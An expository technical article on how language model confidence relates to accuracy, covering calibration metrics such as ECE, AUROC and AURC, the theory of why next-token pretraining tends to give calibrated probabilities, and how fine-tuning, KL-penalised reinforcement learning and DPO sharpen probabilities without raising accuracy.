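# How modifying a trained language model separates its confidence from its accuracy

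## Confidence, accuracy and calibration, and how trained models are modified

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers first train it on a large body of text to produce a base model. They then nearly always train it further to follow instructions, give replies that people prefer, or solve problems whose answers a program can check. Some users also edit individual facts in a finished model. All of these changes alter the probabilities. People still treat the probability of an answer as the model's confidence in it, and software uses that probability to decide which answers to act on and which to pass to a person.

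That use depends on calibration, the agreement between confidence and how often the answers are right. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) write in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that language models are "somewhat well-calibrated" after pretraining, but that fine-tuning by reinforcement learning and long written reasoning both put this at risk. Outsiders can seldom check how well calibrated a released model is. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports on nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3. They found dozens of capability and safety benchmarks but no calibration figures, though they acknowledge they may have missed isolated cases.

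### From logits to the confidence of an answer

For each token in its vocabulary the network's last layer outputs a real number, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose there are only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling every logit changes the probabilities to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, but the same token is still the most likely.

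Benchmarks usually score only the top answer, as right or wrong, so doubling the logits raises confidence from 0.67 to 0.87 without changing accuracy. Accuracy can also change while confidence stays the same. If a model gives two options probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and a small change to its weights swaps them, confidence stays at 0.51, but a right answer becomes wrong or a wrong one becomes right. Training can change either measure alone because accuracy depends on which answer is most probable, while confidence is how probable that answer is.

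In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) observed that during one stretch of an image classifier's training, its error on new images fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities for those images got worse.

The simplest way to measure a language model's confidence in a multiple-choice answer is to take the probability it gives to the token for the chosen option's letter. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) distinguishes this raw probability from a normalised one, which divides it by the total probability on all the option letters. If a model puts 0.30 on "B", a total of 0.10 on the other letters and 0.60 on words such as "The", its raw confidence is 0.30 and its normalised confidence is 0.75. Post-training often changes how a model begins its replies, which can greatly reduce raw confidence without changing how the model ranks the options.

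The letter may also differ from the answer the model goes on to write. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that the most likely first letter didn't match the written answer in over 60% of cases for Llama2-7b-Chat, a small chat model from Meta. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that option probabilities were a natural choice for early base models because those models followed instructions too poorly for their free text to be interpretable. The case for using option probabilities is weaker for later, instruction-tuned models.

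An answer of several tokens has a probability too, the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the question x and the tokens before it:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A model's probability for an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Each is at most one, so long answers tend to come out improbable. Some researchers correct for this by taking the T-th root, where T is the number of tokens. The probability also depends on wording. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, asked a model about a man who had practised for months for his driving test. It gave the correct answer, "devoted", a probability of 0.04, but gave the paraphrase "dedicated" 0.94. One partial remedy they tried was to add up the probabilities of several paraphrases.

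A third method needs no access to probabilities at all. The researcher samples K complete replies to the same question, takes the most common final answer, and uses the share of replies that agree with it as the confidence. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, point out that this is a coarse number: with two samples it can only be 0.5 or 1. It does suit models that reason at length before answering, because it covers the whole path to the answer, where the first token covers almost none of it. (One can also simply prompt the model for a percentage. Such a stated confidence is a separate signal, and it may be well calibrated where the token probabilities are not, or the reverse.)

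### Measures of calibration and of ordering

Take N answers, where answer i has confidence c_i, and let a_i be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model is perfectly calibrated if, at every level of confidence c, a fraction c of the answers are right:

$$P(a = 1 \mid c) = c$$

This is a property of groups. As Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, stresses, it gives no assurance about any single answer.

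The usual estimate is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, often ten or fifteen equal slices of the range from 0 to 1, and compares the average confidence in each bin, conf(b), with the fraction of right answers in it, acc(b):

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b. The result depends on where the bin edges fall, and it is too high when there are few answers per bin.

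ECE has no sign, so it cannot separate overconfidence from underconfidence. For that purpose Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, replace the absolute gap with conf(b) − acc(b). The bins then drop out of the formula. The product n_b · conf(b) is just the sum of the confidences in the bin, and n_b · acc(b) is the number of right answers in it, so

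$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\bigl(\mathrm{conf}(b)-\mathrm{acc}(b)\bigr) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - a_i) = \text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy}$$

A positive signed error means the model is overconfident on average. A signed error of zero is weak evidence of calibration, because errors in opposite directions cancel. For example, a model might get two of five answers right at 0.8 confidence and four of five right at 0.4 confidence. Its mean confidence and accuracy are then both 0.6, so the signed error is zero, but the ECE is 0.4.

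Discrimination is a separate matter: whether right answers have higher confidence than wrong ones, whatever the numbers themselves are. The standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one has the higher confidence; the AUROC is how often the bet wins. Brom's formula counts a tie as half a win:

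$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c^{+} = c^{-})$$

where c⁺ and c⁻ are the confidences of the right and the wrong answer. Ties are common when a model gives many answers the same probability, and some papers print the formula without the second term, which can change the result a good deal.

Ordering matters most to someone who wants to answer only the safer questions. The risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among the answered questions against the share answered, starting with the most confident. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, give an example from image classification: the error rate was about 29% when the classifier answered everything and about 6% when it answered only the more confident half. They proposed the area under this curve (AURC) as a measure of confidence scores. In a form that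 handles ties, which Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, set out, the calculation is

$$\mathrm{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{\sum_i (1-a_i)\,\mathbf{1}[c_i \ge c_j]}{\sum_k \mathbf{1}[c_k \ge c_j]}$$

The AURC is the average, over all answers j, of the error rate among answers at least as confident as j. Lower is better. The AURC also falls when the model simply gets more questions right, which complicates comparing a model before and after training. Geifman and colleagues therefore subtract the AURC that the same answers would have if every correct one were ranked above every wrong one.

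The last family of measures, proper losses, responds to both properties. A proper loss is a scoring rule whose expected value is best when the stated probability is the true one. Examples are the Brier score, which is the average of (c_i − a_i)², and the logarithmic loss that developers use in pretraining. ECE is not a proper loss, because a model that gives every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, can have an ECE close to zero.

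### Ten answers with three sets of confidences

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives five answers with confidence 0.8, and four of them are right. It gives the other five with confidence 0.4, and two of them are right. Accuracy is 0.6. The ECE is zero because the fraction of right answers in each group equals the group's confidence. The AUROC compares each of the 6 right answers with each of the 4 wrong ones, which gives 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 2. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71.

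The next two versions keep the same answers and change only the confidences. In the first, the 0.8s become 0.95 and the 0.4s become 0.7. In the second, all ten confidences become 0.6.

| Confidences | Signed error | ECE | AUROC | AURC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 and 0.7 | +0.225 | 0.225 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| all 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

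The change to 0.95 and 0.7 rescales the confidences. They are too high, by 0.15 in one group and 0.3 in the other, but the order of the answers is the same, so anything that depends only on order is unchanged. Someone with enough labelled answers can learn that 0.95 corresponds to an accuracy of 0.8 and 0.7 to an accuracy of 0.4, and correct the confidences without changing the model.

Changing every confidence to 0.6 removes the ordering. The model's ECE is still perfect, a degenerate case that *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns of, but its confidence is now useless for choosing which answers to trust. No formula applied to the confidences can restore the ordering, because ten equal inputs give ten equal outputs. The missing information has to come from somewhere else. Brom found a partial case in Jev, a commercial model that returns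 probabilities over options supplied by the caller. Jev rounds them to two decimals, and about three quarters of its answers have exactly 1.00 on one option, so those answers can't be ranked against each other by confidence.

Temperature scaling is the common repair for rescaling. It divides all of a model's logits by a positive number T, fitted on labelled examples held out from training. A T above 1 lowers confidence and a T below 1 raises it. The model's ranking of the options within a question stays the same, so its accuracy does too. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other linear rescaling of the logits has this property.

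When questions have more than two options, changing the temperature can change how they rank by confidence. For example, suppose the top option has probability 0.50 and its nearest rival 0.49 on one question, while on another the top option has 0.45 and five others have 0.11 each. Setting T to one half changes the top probabilities to 0.51 and 0.77, so the second question now has the higher confidence. Changing the temperature alone can therefore shift the AUROC somewhat, so a small shift after training is poor evidence that the model has lost information.

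### How developers modify a trained model

In pretraining, the developer runs the network over a very large body of text and adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the token that came next. The loss for each token is the negative logarithm of that probability. Because this is a proper loss, it tends to produce calibrated predictions of text, but it does not depend on whether the text is true. Brom notes that the objective does not require the probability of an answer to match how often that answer is right.

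Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss as pretraining but different data. The developer collects prompts with example answers, in a far smaller set than the pretraining text, and trains the model to give those answers a high probability. The examples may come from human writers or a stronger model, and they determine the style of the replies as well as their content.

Preference training starts from comparisons between replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two replies, and a second network learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the language model to produce replies that this network scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the second network and trains the language model directly on the pairs. It raises the probability of the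 preferred reply relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. Either method can reward a confident tone whether or not the reply is right.

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers replaces the human judge with a program. The model produces many attempts at a problem. The program compares each final answer with the known solution or runs the code against tests, and training makes the attempts that pass more likely. Mathematics is the main subject because its answers are easy to check. In the basic form of this method, a lucky guess receives the same reward as a sound derivation.

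A knowledge edit is much narrower than any of these. It is meant to change the model's answer about one fact to a new one, the edit target, and leave the rest as it was. Hasegawa and colleagues tested three methods. ROME locates the internal layer that contributes most to the old answer and rewrites its weights, treating them as a memory of keys and values. MEND uses small auxiliary networks to convert an ordinary training gradient into a weight update. IKE puts the new fact into the prompt and changes no weights.

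Editing also changes which answer counts as correct. In one of their examples, the edit gives Leonardo DiCaprio Syrian citizenship, so the correct answer changes from "United States of America" to "Syria". An edited model that still answers "United States of America" with 0.9 confidence counts as confidently wrong under this scoring.

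## Theory: why next-token training tends to give calibrated probabilities

Suppose an answer is right 60% of the time and a model gives it a probability of q. The logarithmic loss is −log q when the answer is right and −log(1 − q) when it is wrong. With the sign reversed, so that higher is better, the average score is

$$0.6\log q + 0.4\log(1-q)$$

The slope of the average score, 0.6/q − 0.4/(1 − q), is positive below q = 0.6 and negative above it, so the score is greatest at q = 0.6. In natural logarithms, the average loss is 0.673 at q = 0.6, 0.696 at q = 0.7 and 0.984 at q = 0.9. For any other frequency, the same calculation puts the best q at that frequency, which makes the logarithmic loss proper. Many scoring rules lack this property. If the score were q for a right answer and 1 − q for a wrong one, its average would be 0.4 + 0.2q, and the best choice would be q = 1.

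In pretraining, the "answer" is the next token, so the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs in text like the training text, whether or not the continuation is true.

This argument applies to a predictor with the lowest possible loss, which real models don't reach. A network's fixed size limits what it can represent, and gradient descent only approximately minimizes its loss. Even the lowest-loss model in a restricted family can be badly calibrated. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, give an example from logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the probability of a yes-or-no label. Half of the points are labeled "no" and spread evenly from −3 to 1 on a line, and the other half are labeled "yes" and spread evenly from −1 to 3. Where the groups overlap, from −1 to 1,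 the true probability of "yes" is 0.5 throughout. The fitted curve rises steadily across that stretch, so almost every probability it gives there is wrong. A flat line at 0.5 belongs to the same family and is perfectly calibrated, but it has a higher loss because it also predicts 0.5 at the two ends, where the label is certain.

### Calibration without the best possible model

Błasiok and colleagues prove that calibration depends on a much weaker condition than reaching the global optimum. A trained model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no fixed rule for adjusting its outputs, such as changing every 0.7 to 0.6, lowers its expected loss. If a model is calibrated, its answers at 0.7 are right 70% of the time, and by the calculation above no other number gives a lower loss on them. If a model's answers at 0.7 are right only 60% of the time, changing 0.7 to 0.6 lowers the loss on them from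 0.696 to 0.673.

A model can meet this condition while its loss is far above the lowest possible. Even a model that gives every answer the same confidence can meet it, so the condition doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

A network can't carry out arbitrary rules that jump from one value to the next. Błasiok and colleagues therefore prove a second version for smooth rules, under which similar probabilities get similar adjustments. For the squared loss, let G be the largest reduction that a smooth rule can achieve, and let S be the smooth calibration error, a relative of the ECE that needs no bins. Then

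$$S^2 \le G \le 2S$$

If no smooth rule can cut the squared loss by more than 0.0001, S is at most 0.01. If a cut of 0.01 is still possible, S may be as high as 0.1, so the guarantee is useful only when training has removed even small possible gains. A similar pair of inequalities holds for the logarithmic loss when the rule adjusts logits, as temperature scaling does. For yes-or-no predictions, if some temperature other than 1 lowers the loss on the whole population of cases, the model is miscalibrated.

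Logistic regression fails the test because its logit has to be a linear function of the input, and a linear function can't flatten out only in the middle. Deep networks are more flexible, since a few extra layers could carry out a smooth adjustment. Błasiok and colleagues therefore expect a well-trained network to have already made any such adjustment that lowers the loss. They offer this as a heuristic, not a theorem.

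All these results concern the expected loss on new data. By the end of training, older image classifiers, such as those Guo and colleagues studied, fit their small datasets almost perfectly, so a low training loss no longer meant a low loss on new images. Language models train on so much text, often in a single pass, that their training loss is nearly equal to their loss on new text.

### From tokens to meanings

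A language model outputs a string of tokens, but people want a confidence level for what the string means. Asked for the capital of France, a model may reply "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, which all mean the same thing. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains when training on tokens alone should give calibrated confidence in meanings.

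They start with a rule B that sorts every possible reply z to a question x into a class, such as "Paris" or "Rome". The probability of class k is the total probability of the replies in it:

$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z:\,B_x(z)=k} p(z \mid x)$$

The model's confidence is the probability of the most likely class, and the model is right if the reference answer falls in that class. The probabilities of paraphrases are now added together, so "devoted" and "dedicated" in Jiang and colleagues' driving-test example would count as one answer. We can estimate this confidence by sampling the model repeatedly.

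The central result, Theorem 7, extends the argument about adjustments to these classes. Here, an adjustment multiplies the probability of every reply in the top class by e^τ(c), where c is the model's confidence in that class and τ is any function with values between −1 and 1, and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. By Theorem 7, a model is perfectly calibrated for the classes of B if and only if no such adjustment lowers its expected logarithmic loss.

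Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on questions where its confidence is 0.7. Multiplying the top class's probability by 0.643 (a τ of −0.44) lowers it from 0.70 to 0.45, while the other classes still total 0.30. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 gives the top class 0.60 and the others 0.40. The average loss per question falls by 0.023, the same reduction as in the yes-or-no case, regardless of how many wordings each class contains.

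The proof rests on one derivative. Replace τ by ετ, where ε is a small number. The slope of the expected loss at ε = 0 is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\tau(c)\,(c-a)\bigr]$$

where a is 1 if the reference answer is in the top class and 0 otherwise. If the model is calibrated, c − a averages zero at every level of confidence, so the slope is zero for every τ. The loss is convex in ε, which means that a zero slope marks its minimum. If the model is miscalibrated at some level of confidence, a τ that acts only at that level gives a non-zero slope, and a small step downhill lowers the loss.

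Theorem 7 holds for every model, every way of grouping replies and every set of questions, so it can't establish that any particular model is calibrated. To show that, Nakkiran and colleagues need to assume that pretraining has already made every improvement that is easy for the model to learn. They find this plausible because it doesn't require a globally optimal model, and because developers watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises.

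*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) gives a partial proof based on a lemma about squared loss. Suppose a model's errors, multiplied by some function of the input and the prediction with values between −1 and 1, average to β. Shifting the predictions by β times that function then lowers the loss by at least β². A somewhat larger network can compute the shifted predictions, so at suitable sizes, a network whose loss is close to the lowest for its size can't have a large β for any simple function. The theorem assumes this low loss and doesn't show whether gradient descent reaches it.

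### Predicting one's own answer

It remains to say which gains are easy to learn. A language model writes one token at a time. To make "Paris" answers less likely overall, it has to change the probabilities of its first token, before there is any answer to classify. The change turns out to have a simple form. The rule multiplies the probability of each candidate token by

$$1 + \bigl(e^{\tau(c)} - 1\bigr)\,g$$

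and then rescales, where g is the probability that the reply will end up in the top class if it continues with that token.

In the example above, suppose the first token could be "Paris", "Rome" or "The". After "Paris" g is 1, after "Rome" it is 0, and after "The" it is still 0.7 because that word doesn't indicate the answer. With rescaling, the rule multiplies the probability of "Paris" by 0.86 and that of "Rome" by 1.33, and leaves "The" unchanged. Nakkiran and colleagues prove in their Theorem 10 that a small circuit can compute such changes from the model's original probabilities and the values of g, but whether training would find that circuit is conjecture.

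The adjustment is therefore easy for a model that can predict what answer its own reply will reach. Nakkiran and colleagues simplify this to a testable condition: the model can learn to predict, from the question alone, how often it would give each class of answer. They test this by training a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the model. If the model would write "Paris" in 70 of 100 replies and "Rome" in 30, it must be able to learn to predict those proportions. The test needs no answer key, because the model doesn't have to know which answer is right.

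They claim that a base model that meets this condition will be calibrated, but they call the claim heuristic. Their experiments support it, since nearly all the base models they tested without written reasoning were well calibrated. The claim covers only confidence in the top class. Calibrating the full distribution over many classes would require a far larger family of adjustments, too large to learn from samples, so there is less reason to trust the probability a model gives its second or third choice.

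### A weaker condition from a single threshold

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use a similar argument, but they need much less calibration for their purpose. They divide all plausible texts into valid ones and errors, and write |E| for the number of possible errors. Let A be the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. For birthdays, where each person has 364 wrong dates, A contains the dates to which the model gives more than a 1 in 364 chance. Their miscalibration term compares the share of the model's output that falls in A with the share of training text that does:

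$$\delta = \bigl|\hat p(A) - p(A)\bigr|$$

Now multiply the model's probability for every text in A by a number s, and rescale. Up to a constant, the expected loss becomes

$$\log\bigl(1+(s-1)\,\hat p(A)\bigr) - p(A)\log s$$

At s = 1, where the model's probabilities are unchanged, the slope of this expression is p̂(A) − p(A), so δ is the steepness of the loss at that point. If δ is not zero, some other value of s gives a lower loss. Kalai and colleagues conclude that training should make δ small in any class of models flexible enough to approximate the rescaling. This conclusion depends on the same informal assumption about training as before.

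A small δ is a much weaker property than a small ECE because δ, like the signed error, lets errors at different levels of confidence cancel. Suppose A consists of two groups of texts. The model gives them total probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, while their shares of the training text are 0.3 and 0.4. Both totals are 0.7, so δ is zero, although the model is far off on each group. Kalai and colleagues point out that even a model with no knowledge of language, which gives every text the same probability, has a δ of zero. Every text then falls below the threshold, so A is empty. A small δ is therefore poor evidence that answers at 0.8 confidence are right 80% of the time.

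### Calibrated models that produce falsehoods

Kalai and colleagues use δ in a lower bound on how often a base model produces false statements. This generalises a bound for arbitrary facts in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024). Arbitrary facts are those that nobody could infer from other text, such as what a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday.

Some of these facts appear exactly once in the training text. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, their share is close to the chance that the next such fact in fresh text will be one that the training text didn't contain. A calibrated model has to give about that much probability to statements it has never seen. It can't separate the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. Leaving out terms that are small for large training sets,

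$$\text{rate of falsehoods} \;\gtrsim\; \text{share of facts seen once} - \text{miscalibration}$$

If 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training text, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala prove a version of this bound for ideal conditions: all the training text is true, no document contains more than one such fact, and the unseen statements are all equally likely to be true. They find no statistical reason for a model to produce falsehoods about arithmetic, which follows rules, or about the titles of published papers, which other texts usually repeat.

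A model's probabilities can still be used as its confidence. If a model gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365, the date it writes is almost certainly wrong, but its confidence of about 0.3% is accurate. Someone who reads only the fluent reply can't see how low that confidence is.

Calibration in these two papers means agreement with the distribution of text, which can differ from agreement between confidence and accuracy. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Because it makes no errors, they conclude that it must have a large δ. Yet the answers it gives all have probability 1 and are all correct, so they are perfectly calibrated in the sense of the ECE. The bound therefore doesn't prove that training a model to avoid falsehoods must separate its confidence from its accuracy. Kalai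 and Vempala do suggest such a trade-off in GPT-4, but they note that the evidence comes from a multiple-choice test, which measures a different kind of calibration from the one in their theorem.

### Unfamiliar data, written reasoning and long texts

The argument of Nakkiran and colleagues strictly covers only questions from the distribution on which the model trained. To apply it to benchmarks, they assume that pretraining text is varied enough for a model to behave as if it had trained on each one, and that the model can distinguish between them. If it couldn't, it could be overconfident in mathematics and underconfident in trivia, with the two errors cancelling overall. They expect the argument to fail on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, because when most texts repeat a misconception, a model needs to give the wrong answer a high probability to achieve a low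 loss.

Chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, can break the condition that the model can predict its own answer. On a hard mathematics problem, a model usually can't predict its final answer until it has worked through the steps, which is why the steps help. The adjustment that would correct its confidence is then hard to learn, and pretraining may not teach it. Under this argument, the resulting error could be either overconfidence or underconfidence.

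When a model writes a long text, it continues its own output, and its small errors accumulate. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that approximately minimising the next-token loss makes a model's output indistinguishable from training text to any recurrent neural network of limited size that inspects a window of k tokens, but the windows in this proof follow genuine text.

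Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, tested base models with up to about 70 billion parameters. They compared each model's entropy, the average of −log p over tokens it generates, with its loss on human text. The two are equal in a calibrated model, but the measured entropy rose above the loss as the text grew longer, which means the models spread their probability too widely. Larger models did little better on prose. At a scaling rate typical of the prose results, reducing the gap tenfold would take 10 billion times as much data. The gap shrank faster with scale on code. The case for calibrated base models is therefore strongest for short, direct answers.

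### What the theory predicts for modified models

Theorem 7 applies to modified models as much as to base models, but modifying a model removes the reason to think that training has already made every easy adjustment.

Supervised fine-tuning keeps the logarithmic loss, so Nakkiran and colleagues still expect the model to be calibrated on data like the new examples. This calibration is measured against the example answers, whether or not they are true. With many passes over a small set of examples, the training loss may also fall while the loss on new data rises, as happened with the old image classifiers.

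Reinforcement learning and preference training replace the logarithmic loss with other objectives. Nakkiran and colleagues write that they have no reason to expect calibration after such training, but that their theory doesn't rule it out. The theory gives even less basis for predicting calibration after a knowledge edit. The pretraining text supports the old fact, and the edit raises the probability of a new answer without training the model on text in which that answer is true. Nothing then makes the model's confidence in the new answer match how often such answers are right.

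A modified model may still be calibrated, either because it has kept enough of what it learned in pretraining or because its new objective happens to reward true probabilities. If it is miscalibrated, Theorem 7 implies that some rescaling of the probabilities of its top answers would lower its logarithmic loss on the questions being considered, but training with a different loss or on different data may not have favoured that rescaling.

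## Theory: how fine-tuning and reinforcement learning shift probability without adding correctness

### A reward that is highest at certainty

Suppose a developer uses reinforcement learning to train a model on many questions that look alike to it. It can answer each one with A or B, and A is right 60% of the time. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If the model gives A with probability q, its average reward is

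$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

Unlike the logarithmic loss, this score isn't proper. It is highest at q = 1, so the model does best by always answering A, although A is wrong 40% of the time.

The two objectives also change q differently during training. Let z be the logit of A minus the logit of B. A small increase in z changes the average reward at the rate 0.2q(1 − q) and the average logarithmic score at the rate 0.6 − q. The rate for the logarithmic score is zero at q = 0.6 and negative above it, so training on that score lowers q when it exceeds 0.6. The rate for the reward is positive everywhere, though it shrinks from 0.048 at q = 0.6 to 0.002 at q = 0.99. Training on the reward therefore slows near certainty but, on average, keeps raising q.

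Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) note in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that if one reply has the highest reward, the model with the highest expected reward gives that reply all of its probability. They call this distribution collapse, and it would happen even if the reward were perfect and the model had explored every possible reply. One drawback they mention is that a collapsed model no longer provides a measure of its uncertainty. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) write in *What a Calibrated Probability Hides* that a reward that is linear in the probabilities favours the most common answer, while a proper score favours the true distribution.

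The 60% figure describes the questions as a group. On any single training question, A is either always right or always wrong. If the network can find a feature that separates these cases, training raises accuracy along with confidence, and the extra confidence may be justified. On questions that the network can't tell apart, training raises confidence without raising accuracy.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) argue in *Know When You're Wrong* that PPO and GRPO, the most widely used algorithms, have the same tendency. Both weight each update by an "advantage", which measures how much better a reply scored than a baseline. A reply with even a small positive advantage gains probability at every update, until the model is nearly certain of it. Both algorithms also limit the size of each update, but many small updates can add up to a large change.

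### The optimum under a KL penalty

The usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise:

$$D(p\,\|\,p_0) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

Here p₀ is the starting model and p is the model in training. If r(y) is the reward for answer y, the objective is

$$J(p) = \sum_y p(y)\,r(y) - \beta\,D(p\,\|\,p_0)$$

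where the developer chooses β, the price of drift. Korbak and colleagues show that the best p has a simple form:

$$p^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) also sets out, takes two steps. Taking logarithms of the formula for p* gives r(y) = β log(p*(y)/p₀(y)) + β log Z. Putting this into the objective gives

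$$J(p) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,D(p\,\|\,p^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on p, and the second is greatest when p equals p*.

For two answers, the formula multiplies the old odds by a factor that depends on the difference in reward:

$$\frac{p^*(A)}{p^*(B)} = \frac{p_0(A)}{p_0(B)}\times e^{(r(A)-r(B))/\beta}$$

A reward for politeness that the model can earn equally well with either answer therefore cancels, and confidence stays the same.

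Suppose the base model is calibrated on the questions where A is right 60% of the time, so it gives A a probability of 0.60 and B 0.40. The expected rewards are 0.6 and 0.4. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of A over B by e², or 7.39, which raises them from 1.5 to 11.1. The probability of A rises from 0.60 to 0.917, but A is still the top answer and is still right 60% of the time.

| β | Probability of A | Signed error of the top answer | Accuracy of a sampled answer |
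|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 0.600 | 0 | 52.0% |
| 1 | 0.647 | +0.047 | 52.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.691 | +0.091 | 53.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.917 | +0.317 | 58.3% |
| 0.05 | 0.988 | +0.388 | 59.8% |

The last column shows why a developer might want this change. Chat models often sample their replies instead of always taking the most likely one. The base model samples A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, so its sampled answers are right only 52% of the time. Sharpening its probabilities gives users better answers, even though it makes the probabilities worse as estimates.

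Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the old probabilities as the prior and e^(r/β) as the evidence. In the worked case, only evidence 7.39 times as likely if A were right as if B were right would justify a factor of 7.39. The model has received no such evidence about any particular question. The rewards of 0.6 and 0.4 only repeat information already in its probabilities, and the factor's size depends on the developer's choice of β.

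If there are two options, the base model is calibrated and the reward measures correctness, a higher base confidence always leads to a higher final confidence, even though the final confidences are too high. With β = 0.1, base confidences of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 become 0.917, 0.9994 and 0.99996. Labelled answers are therefore enough to correct the final confidences, unless software has already rounded the last two to 1.00.

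A reward based on people's preferences can change how questions rank by the model's confidence. Suppose raters like the wording of the top answer to one question, which gives it an advantage of 0.3, and have no preference among the answers to another. Base confidences of 0.6 and 0.7 then become 0.968 and 0.7. No formula applied to the final confidences can reliably restore the original order, because 0.968 could also have come from a question on which the base model was already very confident.

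Under this formula, reinforcement learning multiplies the probabilities that the model already gives, so a new answer that starts near zero needs an enormous factor to become likely. In practice, the model also has to produce the answer before it can be rewarded. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, rewarded models only for producing a particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which initially gave the quotation a probability of about 3.5%, eventually learned to produce it, but Qwen3-1.7B, which started at about 0.5%, never did. However, they found that rewarding partial progress could teach behaviour that the base model almost never showed.

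### Preference pairs and probability ratios

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) comes from the same formula. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the Bradley–Terry model of choice. In this model, the chance that a rater prefers reply y_w to reply y_l is σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). They replace each reward with β log(p/p₀) + β log Z. The log Z term is the same for both replies, so it cancels, and the loss for one pair is

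$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p(y_w)}{p_0(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{p(y_l)}{p_0(y_l)}\right)$$

The loss depends only on how much training has changed the odds between the two replies, not on how probable either one is. Suppose the starting model gives the preferred reply a probability of 0.30 and the rejected reply 0.20. One trained model gives them 0.60 and 0.10, and another gives them 0.06 and 0.01. Both have multiplied the odds by four, so both have the same loss. But the second model has moved 0.43 of the probability from these two replies to replies that no rater compared.

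DPO's loss is a proper scoring rule, but it scores predictions of which reply a rater will choose rather than whether a reply is correct. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the first of two replies. The loss is lowest when the σ term equals 0.6, which requires the odds of the model writing the first reply rather than the second to grow by a factor of 1.5^(1/β), or 57.7 when β = 0.1. If these are the only possible replies and their starting probabilities were 0.60 and 0.40, the σ term matches the raters' 60% preference when the model writes the first reply 98.9% of the time. If the data contain only one judgement per pair, or if the raters all agree, no finite odds minimise the loss, so training keeps pushing the odds further towards the preferred reply.

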